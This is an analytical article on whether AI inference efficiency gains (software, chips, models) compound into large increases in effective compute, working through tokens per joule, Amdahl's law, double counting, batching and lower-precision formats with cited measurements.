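# Do inference efficiency gains compound into large increases in effective compute?

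## What tokens per watt and effective compute measure

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as answers or computer code. Inference efficiency is the amount of output a company gets from a given stock of chips or supply of electricity. It matters to forecasters as well as engineers because demand for AI services is growing faster than companies can build data centres. Better software, chips and models each raise a data centre's output, and AI systems now help to produce all three. Some developers expect these gains to compound until an existing data centre can do the work of a much larger one. The size of the gain they expect depends on what counts as output and on what "existing" and "compound" mean.

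### Training, inference and tokens

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Inference runs the trained model without changing its weights. In both cases, the model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word.

Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and for each new token they read the weights and the user's KV cache from memory again. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, usually limits decode.

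Operators spread the time spent reading weights across many users by batching, which means serving them all in the same step with one pass through the weights. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per step, whether the rack serves 200 users or 800. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, each extra user adds to total output until there are about 870. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output, and a larger batch only slows each user down.

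A technique that speeds up only one phase of inference has a limited effect on the whole service. In speculative decoding, for example, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates the gain at a factor of three for decode but only 1.6 to 2 for the whole service, because prefill runs no faster. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, by which the unimproved part of a job limits the overall speed-up.

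### From watts to useful work

Four quantities determine the output of a data centre:

*useful work per second = facility power × share of power reaching the chips × tokens per joule × useful work per token*

"Tokens per watt", the figure in most announcements, is shorthand for tokens per second per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is the same as tokens per joule, as *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis of OpenAI's first chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out. Multiplying tokens per joule by power gives tokens per second. Useful work has no agreed unit. It means whatever the customer wanted, such as a resolved support request or a program that passes its tests, and comparisons make sense only on a fixed task.

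*Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as the conversion of energy into tokens, gives rough values for the physical terms. Operators track the power lost to cooling and distribution with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power entering the site divided by the power delivered to the computing equipment. The paper gives an industry average of about 1.56 and 1.08 to 1.09 for the leading sites, so about 64% of the power reaches the equipment at an average site and about 92% at the leading ones. An average site could therefore gain at most a factor of 1.56 by eliminating these losses, and a leading site less than 10%.

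A 100-megawatt site with average PUE delivers about 64 megawatts to its computers. At 3.5 joules per token, the paper's anchor for a model of about 65 billion weights on Nvidia's older H100 chips, that power supports at most 18 million tokens per second. Real sites produce less because requests arrive unevenly and operators keep some capacity in reserve. With the paper's utilisation range of 0.3 to 0.7, the site would deliver between 5 and 13 million tokens per second. The four-term identity has no separate term for utilisation, so idle capacity counts as fewer tokens per joule of available power.

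The table shows which kinds of improvement affect each term. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation of a model on a chip.

| Term | What raises it | Do the chips stay in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | Grid connections, on-site generators | An expansion, not an efficiency gain |
| Share of power reaching the chips | Better cooling and power distribution | Yes |
| Tokens per joule | Faster kernels, simpler number formats, better batching and scheduling | Yes |
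| Tokens per joule | A new generation of chips | No |
| Useful work per token | More capable models, better management of the text a model works from | Yes |

The terms are not independent. A larger model usually spends more joules on each token but may need fewer tokens to finish the job, while a smaller one does the reverse. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) warns finance chiefs that cheap tokens can mean more attempts, more time or more human review. Useful work per token can also change without any change to the model. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that better retention of earlier reasoning and better context management raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. These are the developer's own figures, for one benchmark.

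*Position* argues that a gain in tokens per joule counts only at equal quality and equal response time, because an operator can always raise throughput by making users wait or by serving a worse model. Any such claim also needs to specify which equipment's power it includes. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives its chip an advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 times per watt at peak throughput, based on the rated power of each chip package, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño. According to Shan and colleagues, 128 of these chips sit in a pair of racks that draws roughly 160 kilowatts, while the chips' ratings add up to about 90 kilowatts. OpenAI's figure therefore excludes more than two-fifths of the racks' power and all of the cooling. The advantage carries over to a whole site only if the rival system's overheads are in the same proportion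 to its chips' rated power.

### Effective compute for inference and for training

Effective compute is physical computing capacity multiplied by how efficiently its owner uses it, relative to a stated base year and a stated purpose. If a company has the same chips as in 2025 and now draws four times as many tokens of the same quality from them, its effective compute for inference is four times the 2025 level. (*Position* uses the phrase more narrowly, for the arithmetic throughput that chips achieve in practice.)

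The definition should state the purpose because training and inference use chips differently. When a model trains on existing text, the chips process all the tokens of a passage in parallel, as in prefill, then run a second pass to work out how each weight should change. They don't generate an answer token by token, so speculative decoding and a more compact KV cache don't help. Other gains help both training and inference, such as better cooling and faster kernels for the large matrix multiplications that training and prefill share. Hardware can also be specialized for one purpose. Jalapeño is an inference chip, and OpenAI says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and others for both training and inference. A tenfold gain in inference efficiency could therefore leave the speed of ordinary training unchanged.

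Part of the gain can still reach training indirectly, and the simplest route is reallocation. Suppose that a company devotes a share *s* of its chips to inference and the rest to training, that inference becomes *g* times as efficient, and that customers want no more tokens than before. The company can then move the freed chips across, and its training capacity grows by a factor of

(1 − *s*/*g*) / (1 − *s*)

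If half of the chips run inference, a tenfold gain in inference efficiency multiplies training capacity by 1.9. If four-fifths run inference, the same gain multiplies it by 4.6. The limits are 2 and 5, because even an infinite gain could only free all the chips for training.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption about customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing about 3.4 times a year, while its proxies for token demand grow about tenfold, though it calls those proxies imperfect because they mix large and small models. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), expects efficiency to increase consumption. She cites the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource once it becomes cheaper to use. A company facing such growth in demand may well use its freed chips to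 serve customers. The chips must also be able to train models. If they can't, the company can still move their power to training. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* describes operators shifting power between training runs and inference within a fixed site total.

Inference gains speed up training more directly in reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, so making it faster shortens the training run. If, for illustration, generation takes half of the run's computing time, making it ten times as fast makes the whole run 1.8 times as fast. If it takes four-fifths, the run becomes 3.6 times as fast. Training therefore speeds up by less than inference does,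 and the speedup depends on the share of training time spent generating attempts.

### Why the denominator is watts

A company could equally measure its output per chip or per dollar, but output per watt has become prominent because electricity is the input many developers cannot quickly buy more of. OpenAI states its computing capacity in gigawatts, and The American Bazaar reported that it grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Shan and colleagues judge that data-centre power, rather than budget or floor space, currently limits the company. They also quote Nvidia's presentation at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026: "The data center is power limited today." In October, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called power "one of the major bottlenecks" for the next couple of years, and Elon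 Musk said that power, cooling and infrastructure held back deployment more than chips did.

Nvidia sells each new generation of chips on its output per watt, so its claims need independent support. Evidence from outside the chip industry also points to a power shortage. In *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh says she expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to overrun the one to two years that their developers are counting on. Local politics may lengthen the delays, since voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Arshad also reports an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that since 2000 power to data centres has grown by 19% a year on average and the capacity of the US grid by 2%. These figures are weak evidence of a shortage today, because they are averages over a quarter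 of a century, and data centres started from almost nothing and took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025.

Power is one of several scarce inputs. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the company had largely sold its cloud capacity through 2027. Mint's *Amazon AWS cloud capacity sold out through 2027* reports that he named memory as well as electricity as a constraint, and saw no end to the memory shortage in 2027. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on the company's 17 November results call that demand still exceeded supply and that Nvidia was working to obtain more silicon wafers, substrates and advanced packaging, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Bloomberg column by Chris Bryant, who thinks AI companies could instead end up with more chips than working buildings to put them in.

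*Position* models a site's output as the lower of two limits, one set by its chips and the other by its power supply. When power is the lower limit, halving the joules per token doubles the output. When chips are the lower limit, the same saving reduces the electricity bill but adds no tokens unless it also makes the chips faster. Tokens per watt is therefore the right measure for a site that is already using all its available power, but a poor one for a site that is waiting for memory.

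### Same chips or same power

"More from existing infrastructure" can mean keeping the chips and changing only the software or the model, or keeping the building and its power supply while replacing the chips. These two approaches differ in cost and in the size of their gains.

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to optimise its production software and cut the end-to-end cost of serving its models by 20% on the same chips. If cost is proportional to chip time, those chips can produce 1.25 times the output. Much larger gains are possible while software is new, but software for a mature fleet already includes gains of that kind. Shan and colleagues saw throughput on Jalapeño more than double at certain settings in less than two weeks, on engineering samples that OpenAI had been running for about three months.

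Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks produce 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as its GB200 racks. They compare Rubin results published by Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave with GB200 results from 2025, so that the software for both systems is at a similarly early stage. An operator whose GB200 racks have improved since then would initially gain less from replacing them. The operator must also pay for the new racks and find a supplier with some to sell, so the chip shortage is still a constraint.

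### Three meanings of "compound"

Developers use "compound" for three different processes. One is stacking, in which several gains apply to one system at the same time and their multipliers may be multiplied together. Friar describes stacking when she writes that AI progress "compounds fastest when the entire system improves together", as does NVIDIA when it advises operators to stack workload improvements on top of infrastructure improvements.

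Repetition means finding the same kind of gain in successive years or generations. NVIDIA claims a millionfold rise in inference throughput per megawatt across six generations of chips. That would average at least tenfold per generation, well above the 5.4-fold gain that Shan and colleagues give for the latest generation. However, NVIDIA doesn't specify the workload or method behind its figure.

Feedback is a stronger claim because it means that one gain makes the next come sooner. OpenAI writes in *Building abundant intelligence* that "these gains compound", explaining that more capable models help its teams discover new efficiencies, which let the same infrastructure support more work. The 20% cut in serving costs shows that a model can help with one round of improvement. For full feedback, the extra AI work must go into finding further gains and make the next round arrive earlier.

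The difference is largely one of timing. Three gains of 1.5 times, applied to one system today, immediately multiply its output by 3.4 if they do not overlap. At one such gain a year, the same increase takes three years. If each gain also shortened the wait for the next by a third, the third gain would arrive after about 25 months instead of 36.

The question is how far tokens per joule and useful work per token can rise at a site with a fixed power supply, both with its current chips and with possible replacements. The answer depends on whether gains measured separately still multiply when combined in a working service, how long the same kinds of gain keep recurring, and whether more efficient AI systems help produce the next gain sooner.

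## The argument that separate gains multiply

A data centre's output is a product of several terms, so a gain in any one of them multiplies the total. Suppose that better software triples the tokens a chip produces from each joule, that a new chip triples them again, and that a better model finishes the same jobs with a third of the tokens. If the three improvements are independent, so that the new chip runs the better software and the better model runs on both, the data centre does 27 times as much work from the same power supply.

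The total gain can be large even if the gain at each layer is modest. Three teams that each improve their own layer by a factor of three would together produce a 27-fold improvement, as would six teams that each achieve a factor of about 1.7. The argument relies only on multiplying these gains, so it doesn't require AI to speed up research.

### Who makes the argument

Friar's remark about the entire system improving together belongs to this line of reasoning. Her system runs from data centres and chips through frontier models to OpenAI's developer platform, products and devices, "with each layer strengthening the next". Only some of these layers affect how much work a watt can do, since products and devices mainly bring in users and revenue. Friar doesn't quantify the total gain. She reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading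 model, but a comparison with another model at one moment doesn't show how much OpenAI's own data centres have gained.

Two Microsoft executives make similar claims. Rani Borkar, who runs the company's cloud hardware organisations, writes in Microsoft's *The yield imperative* that "losses and gains compound" across the layers. She expresses useful output as capability × deployment velocity × utilisation. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote in April 2025 of "multiple compounding S curves" in training, inference and systems design, according to Laptop Mag's *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"*.

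Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI gives the largest figure in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026), forecasting a further 1,000-fold increase in effective compute by the end of 2028. He attributes the growth to better chips, memory, networks and software that "combine and reinforce each other", but also to record investment in new data centres. Because the forecast includes both efficiency gains and new construction, it provides little evidence about what existing sites could do.

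### An estimate of the combined gain

In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) estimated how much energy a query uses now and how far techniques already in use or close to it could reduce that. They simulated 10,000 queries to models with more than 200 billion weights, running on servers with Nvidia H100 chips. The median query, with an answer of about 300 tokens, used 0.31 watt-hours.

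They then sorted the available improvements into three groups and took a range of multipliers for each from the technical literature. Each row of the table applies one group and leaves the other two at the baseline.

| Group | Examples | Range of multipliers | Median energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Smaller models trained to imitate large ones, simpler number formats, shorter reasoning | 1.5 to 10 | 0.08 Wh |
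| Serving | Separate chips for prefill and decode, better KV cache management, routing easy queries to small models | 1.5 to 5 | 0.11 Wh |
| Hardware and data centre | New chips, power management, cooling | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.16 Wh |

Oviedo and colleagues multiply the gains from hardware, serving and the model to get a total. Their cautious case combines 1.5 from hardware, 2 from serving and 2.5 to 3 from the model, for a total of about 8 or 9. Their optimistic case combines 2, 2.5 and 4, for a total of 20. In the version published in the journal *Joule*, they conclude that the improvements "could together" cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. They do not multiply the tops of the three ranges, which would give 125, because the techniques overlap and operators face trade-offs in deploying them.

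The authors, all Microsoft employees, used judgement to choose factors within each range. Multiplying the three separate reductions in the table gives about 21, almost the same as the optimistic total, so the optimistic case makes little allowance for overlap. They took their multipliers from studies of different models and machines, and nobody tested a single service before and after all the changes. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, repeats both totals but warns that the gains depend on operators putting the techniques into production without losing model quality.

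The estimate counts energy per query, a broader measure than tokens per watt, so a shorter answer or a smaller model counts as a gain. Most of the hardware factor requires new chips. Without that factor, the cautious and optimistic cases fall to about 5 and 10.

Multiplying separate gains is valid under four conditions. Each gain must apply to the whole workload, no improvement may be counted twice, each gain must stay the same size when combined with the others, and every measurement must hold answer quality and response time constant.

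### Coverage and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies when a gain covers only part of a job. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions executed by computers of the time were housekeeping, such as managing data, and could not run in parallel. He thought designers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that even unlimited parallel processing could raise throughput only five to seven times. He argued that effort spent on parallel processing was "wasted" unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

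Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but the formula that bears his name takes only a few steps. Let the original run time be 1. An improvement makes a fraction *f* of that time *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − *f*, and the improved part now takes *f*/*s*. The speed-up is the old run time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

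As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*). If an improvement covers 90% of the run time, making that part ten times as fast makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast raises the overall speed-up to 9.2, and no improvement to that part alone can raise it above 10. The other 10% takes as long as before while the total run time falls, so its share of the run time rises from 10% to 53% and then to 92%.

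Suleyman's own figures show a similar loss. Eight H100 chips trained a small language model called BERT in 5.5 minutes, and 256 of them took just under 20 seconds. Thirty-two times as many chips made training only about 16.5 times as fast, because communication between the chips took up much of the time.

The formula applies equally well to energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy of a typical request to a coding assistant, with a prompt of 68,000 tokens and an answer of 247. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, is 1,788 joules, of which prefill uses 1,208, reading the KV cache during decode uses 574, and the remaining work uses 6.

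Most of the prompt repeats text that the assistant has already processed. With prefix caching, the operator keeps the earlier results and processes only 5,000 new tokens. This cuts prefill energy by a factor of 13.6, but total energy by a factor of only 2.7, to 669 joules. Reading the KV cache uses as much energy as before, so its share of the total rises from 32% to 86%. These figures come from a formula that the researchers fitted to measurements of 13 models, with an average error of about 12%, so the exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern.

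### Double counting

Two published figures may include the same improvement, and number formats make this easy to miss. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits rather than 8 halves the memory traffic needed to read them, and recent chips can also do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers. A chip maker may test its new chip with 4-bit numbers and the old one with 8-bit numbers. The result then includes the gain from the 4-bit format, so a buyer who multiplies it by a separate figure for 4-bit numbers counts that gain twice.

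Oviedo and colleagues guard against this by leaving better number formats out of their hardware range. They cite a benchmark in which Nvidia's B200 produced 2.8 to 3.4 times as many tokens per chip as the H100, and a SemiAnalysis finding that arithmetic per watt rose by only 47% to 82% when both generations used the same format. Number formats explain only part of the difference, because one figure is per chip and the other per watt. Still, a forecaster who took the benchmark figure as the hardware gain and then multiplied it by a gain from 4-bit numbers would probably overstate the total.

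Their other groups still overlap somewhat. The model group includes distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The serving group includes routing, in which software sends easy queries to a small model. Both save energy by giving work to smaller models. If distillation made the main model use as little energy as the small one, routing would save no more energy.

### Gains that weaken each other

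Two gains can also interfere when neither contains the other. Speculative decoding and 4-bit weights both speed up decode, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested them separately and together in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*. In ordinary decode, a chip leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle while it reads the weights. Speculative decoding uses that idle capacity to check its draft tokens. Smaller weights take less time to read, so they leave less idle capacity for checking.

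The tests used EAGLE-2, a method that proposes a branching tree of candidate tokens. On an Nvidia A100 chip running Llama-3-8B with 16-bit weights, checking a tree of 60 candidates took less than 1.2 times as long as generating one token normally. With 4-bit weights, it took 1.8 times as long. The model accepted almost as many candidates in both cases, so each round of checking took longer relative to normal generation but produced no more text. Even if proposing the candidates took no time, this would cut the speed-up from speculative decoding by at least a third. On a consumer graphics card, adding EAGLE-2 to the small model with 4-bit weights brought no further speed-up.

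*Position* multiplies two gains of this kind. Using measurements from several sources, it gives 3.5 joules per token for a standard model, 1.2 with 4-bit numbers, and 1.1 with a compressed KV cache. It gives 0.35 joules for both together, a tenfold gain, but labels this figure a projection. The compressed cache saves energy largely by making room for a batch of 24 users instead of 8, so each reading of the weights serves more users. If the 4-bit format applies only to the weights, it also saves energy on reading them. The two gains multiply in full only while reading the weights remains the main use of energy. Once arithmetic becomes the main use, further savings on reading add little.

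The hardware also affects the size of a software gain. In *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 7 billion weights on three Nvidia chips. Using 4-bit weights made decode 2.9 times as fast on the L4, a cheap chip, but only 1.9 times as fast on the H100. An operator who measured the gain on the L4 and then moved to the H100 would get a speedup about a third smaller.

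Efficiency gains can also stop raising output when another resource becomes the limit. Suppose a site has enough power for 100 units of output and enough chips for 150. Two changes each cut energy per token by a factor of 1.4 without making the chips any faster. Together they would raise output to 196 units if power were the only limit, but the chips can produce only 150.

### Equal quality and equal response time

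*Position* proposes using benchmarks of reasoning and of retrieval from long texts to check that quality is equal. Speed tests alone can miss a loss of quality. When Tumkur and colleagues stored the KV cache in an 8-bit format without calibrating it to the model, throughput looked normal, but the model answered none of 200 school-level mathematics questions correctly. A calibrated version might have worked. Using 8-bit weights did work, making decode about 1.6 times as fast while keeping 99.4% of the original accuracy.

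Their result for 4-bit weights depended on how they marked the answers. When they required a strict answer format, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72%, just below the minimum they had set. When they accepted correct answers in any format, accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for the original model. With only 200 questions, neither difference is reliable. But an operator whose software needs strictly formatted answers may have to reject an efficiency gain that a chatbot company could accept.

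The same limit on response time can constrain several efficiency gains. A better scheduler may raise output by forming larger batches, until users are waiting as long as the operator will allow. A more compact KV cache would free memory for even larger batches, but using them would exceed that limit. Each change could raise output 1.5 times when measured alone, but the second adds little once the first is in place.

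### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An operator runs its models with 8-bit numbers and wants more tokens from the same power supply. Its engineers have written kernels that run 1.8 times as fast as the old ones, for operations that take up 60% of the run time. A supplier offers a chip that produces three times as many tokens per joule as the old chip, based on a test that ran the new chip with 4-bit numbers and the old one with 8-bit numbers. Switching to 4-bit numbers doubles output on either chip, and better scheduling multiplies it by 1.5. Power draw stays constant, so a shorter run time saves energy in proportion.

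| Calculation | Kernels | New chip and 4-bit numbers | Scheduling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every figure | 1.8 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Correct the kernels' coverage | 1.36 | 6 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Remove the double counting | 1.36 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Kernels don't carry over to the new chip | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Amdahl's law reduces the kernel gain from 1.8 to 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/1.8), or 1.36. The supplier's factor of three already includes the doubling from 4-bit numbers, so the chip contributes only 1.5. Together, the chip and the 4-bit format give a factor of three rather than six. These two corrections reduce the total from 16.2 to 6.1.

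The gain from the kernels may not carry over, either because engineers tuned them for the old chip or because the supplier's test already used kernels that were just as good. Suleyman recalls researchers who spent weeks tuning a model, only for the next generation of hardware to make their work "almost irrelevant overnight". The gain may also carry over only in part. If the new kernels run on the new chip but the operations they cover take only 40% of its run time, they contribute a factor of 1.22 and the total is 5.5.

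The corrections also change the case for buying the chip. If the operator keeps its old chips, the kernels, 4-bit numbers and scheduling give a combined gain of 1.36 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.1. Replacing the chips raises the gain by only 10% at first, to 4.5, and then to 6.1 once engineers have reproduced the kernel gain on the new hardware. If 4-bit numbers fail the operator's quality test, the 6.1 falls to 3.1.

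### When the product is too low

The corrections so far all reduce the total, but multiplying separate gains can also understate it, as Amdahl's law shows. Suppose prefill and decode each take half of a job's run time. Making only one of them ten times as fast speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying the two whole-job gains gives 3.3, but making both changes speeds up the job by a factor of 10. Multiplying the two component gains would give 100. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a figure describes a component or the whole job, because multiplying component figures exaggerates the combined gain, while multiplying whole-job figures can understate it.

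The coding-assistant estimates from Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues show the same effect with more realistic proportions. A hypothetical second technique that halved the energy spent on reading the KV cache would reduce total energy use by a factor of only 1.19 without prefix caching, but by a factor of 1.75 with it, because cache reading would then account for most of the energy. Together, the two techniques would reduce the total by a factor of 4.7, compared with 3.2 from multiplying their separate effects. This is the strongest argument for Friar's emphasis on the entire system, because it shows that improving one part can make improvements to the rest more valuable.

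Co-design can go further by changing how the parts fit together. Borkar writes that the biggest constraints are "rarely solved in the layer where they appear", and that trade-offs that seemed inherent often come from the architecture. Her example is memory, where model designers can shrink the KV cache, chip designers can move data more efficiently, and compilers can place data closer to the processor. She gives no measurements comparing each change alone with all of them together, so her account explains how the changes could reinforce each other but not by how much.

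Zhang and colleagues found that EAGLE-2 worked poorly with 4-bit weights, so they placed a small model between the drafting stage and the large model. The small model checks the tree of drafted candidates and passes on a single sequence, which leaves the large model far fewer candidates to check. On a 4-bit Llama-3-70B, the redesigned method gave a 2.78-fold speed-up and ran 1.31 times as fast as EAGLE-2. The redesign recovered at least some of what the plain combination had lost, but this doesn't show that the two techniques together now exceed the product of their separate gains.

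The comparison by Tumkur and colleagues does not settle the matter either. Nine of their 15 stacked set-ups reached the frontier, compared with nine of the 21 single techniques. A set-up is on the frontier if no other set-up is at least as good on quality, speed and cost and better on one of them. Stacking can therefore be worthwhile, but a stack can reach the frontier even if its gain is well below the product of the separate gains. The researchers also simulated many of the combinations from 54 measured set-ups, and they had no measurements for sparse attention, which several of the stacks use.

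A direct test of two changes, A and B, needs four measurements of the whole service: with neither change, with A alone, with B alone and with both. All four must use the same requests, quality floor and response-time limit. The combined speed-up divided by the product of the separate ones is above 1 if the changes reinforce each other and below 1 if they interfere. This ratio is about 1.5 in the coding-assistant calculation. The number of measurements doubles with each additional change, so a full test of the four gains in the worked example would take 16.

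Sometimes no such test is possible. OpenAI developed Jalapeño together with the software and models that run on it, so the chip has no natural "hardware only" result. Its measured gain over rival chips already includes some of the benefit of co-design, and multiplying that gain by a separate figure for the same software would count the benefit twice. Finding the total gain takes only two measurements, one of the old service and one of the complete new one, with the same work and the same boundary for counting power. A total above the product of the separately measured whole-service gains would be evidence that the parts reinforce each other. Neither Friar nor Borkar has published such a comparison, and the 8-to-20-fold estimate doesn't contain one.

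## More tokens from the same chips

Serving software is usually the cheapest part of the system to improve, because an operator can install a new version on chips it already owns. Most serving methods reduce how much data a chip reads from memory for each token. Several of them reduce the same memory reads, so their combined gain is often smaller than the product of their separate gains.

### Bytes per token

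When a chip decodes for only a few users, reading the weights and KV caches takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal et al., 2026) measured a memory bandwidth of 2.28 terabytes (TB) per second and an arithmetic rate of 719 trillion operations per second on an Nvidia H100. The chip can do about 316 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but decode for a single user needs only about 10 per byte. Reading from memory also uses more energy than arithmetic. For the related GH200 chip, the paper cites figures of about 93 picojoules to read a byte and about 0.5 for a 16-bit operation.

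An invented example shows how this determines output. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, has 40 gigabytes (GB) of weights. The chip reads 8 TB per second and serves 64 users, each with a KV cache of 0.5 GB. For each step it reads the weights once and all 64 caches:

40 GB + 64 × 0.5 GB = 72 GB

At 8 TB per second this takes 9 milliseconds. The step produces 64 tokens, so the chip delivers about 7,100 tokens per second.

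If the operator stores the weights in half as many bytes, each step reads 52 GB and takes 6.5 milliseconds. Output rises to about 9,800 tokens per second, only 1.38 times the original, because the caches are still the same size. Halving the caches alone raises output by a factor of 1.29. Halving both doubles output, which is more than the factor of about 1.78 from multiplying the two separate gains.

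### The Token-Energy Law

Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, extended this kind of accounting from time to energy. Their equation, published in October, is:

energy per token = *c* + *α* × *W*/*B* + *β* × *K*(*L* + 1) + *P* × *τ*

*W* is the size of the weights in gigabytes, and *B* is the average number of tokens that the chip produces in each step. *K* is the cache size for one token of text, and *L* is the average number of earlier tokens that the model consults for each new one. The 1 accounts for writing the new token's own entry to the cache. *τ* is the total decode time divided by the number of tokens produced for all users. The researchers fit the other four constants to measurements of each combination of model and hardware. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on Nvidia's GB300 chip, they found:

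| Term | What it represents | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Fixed energy for each token | 0.0099 joules |
| *α* × *W*/*B* | Reading the weights, a cost that the whole batch shares | 0.117 joules per GB |
| *β* × *K*(*L* + 1) | Reading and extending one user's cache | 0.192 joules per GB |
| *P* × *τ* | Energy that depends on elapsed time | 199 watts |

To test the equation, the team fitted the constants at some batch sizes and text lengths, then used them unchanged to predict the energy at others. They used three dense models with 7 to 14 billion weights, on GH200 and GB300 chips. Across 374 test runs, the predicted average for every setting was within 3.73% of the measurement. When requests finished at different times and the batch shrank, the error stayed below 1%. The equation needed both the bytes and time terms. On the GB300, leaving out time raised the largest error to 28–35%,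 depending on the model, and leaving out bytes raised it to 11–29%.

The law covers only the energy that GPU boards use during decode, for dense models with 16-bit numbers. It also takes the decode time as an input, so an operator planning a new system would need a separate way to predict speed. Niu works for NVIDIA, and the other three researchers are at Texas institutions.

The GB300 constants give about 0.21 joules per token for the invented example, falling to 0.16 when the weights take half as many bytes. Tokens per joule rise by a factor of 1.27, compared with 1.38 for speed. The energy gain is smaller mainly because a gigabyte of cache takes more energy to process than a gigabyte of weights, and compressing the weights does not shrink the cache. This calculation is only a rough extrapolation. It implies a power draw of nearly 1,500 watts, above the 1,300-watt limit of the chips in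 the tests, so a real chip would have to run more slowly. Still, a power-limited site could gain less from compressed weights than a speed test suggests.

### Batching

Batching increases *B*, so more users share each read of the weights. With one user, the chip in the example produces about 200 tokens per second, and with 64 it produces 36 times as many. No batch size could raise its output above 16,000 tokens per second, because at that rate the chip would spend all its time reading caches.

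*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. An operator that already runs large batches has less to gain. For Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversation, the energy per token fell from 0.209 joules with 128 users to 0.151 with 512, a factor of 1.4.

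Batching makes each user wait longer for each token. Ma and colleagues found that going from 1 user to 32 lengthened the wait between tokens by 9% to 34% on dense models. On mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, the wait grew 2.5 to 4 times. Different users' tokens use different experts, so the chip has to read more of the weights for a larger batch.

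Memory also limits the batch size. One H100 running GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had room for only 64 users. With two H100s, Chung and colleagues could serve 2,048 users and cut the lowest energy per token by 68%. The owner of a fleet of H100s could thus triple the tokens per joule for this model by pairing chips it already has. Pairing doesn't help when one chip has enough memory. A single B200 could already hold 3,072 users, and a second only added overhead.

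### Lower-precision numbers

Storing numbers in fewer bits reduces *W*, *K* or both, and recent chips also do arithmetic faster in these shorter formats. But the chip has to convert and rescale values, which takes time and energy. Chung and colleagues compared an 8-bit format, FP8, with the usual 16-bit one and found that the benefit depended on the batch.

| Users in the batch | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median change in energy per token |
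|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17 to 64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
| 65 to 256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

In small batches, the conversions outweighed the savings from the shorter numbers. In large batches, the median saving corresponds to a factor of only 1.12, and the best saving, 29%, to a factor of 1.4. Both are well below the factor of 2 expected from the number of bits. They are also below the 1.6-fold increase in decode speed that Tumkur and colleagues measured with 8-bit weights, although that test measured speed and used different models and software.

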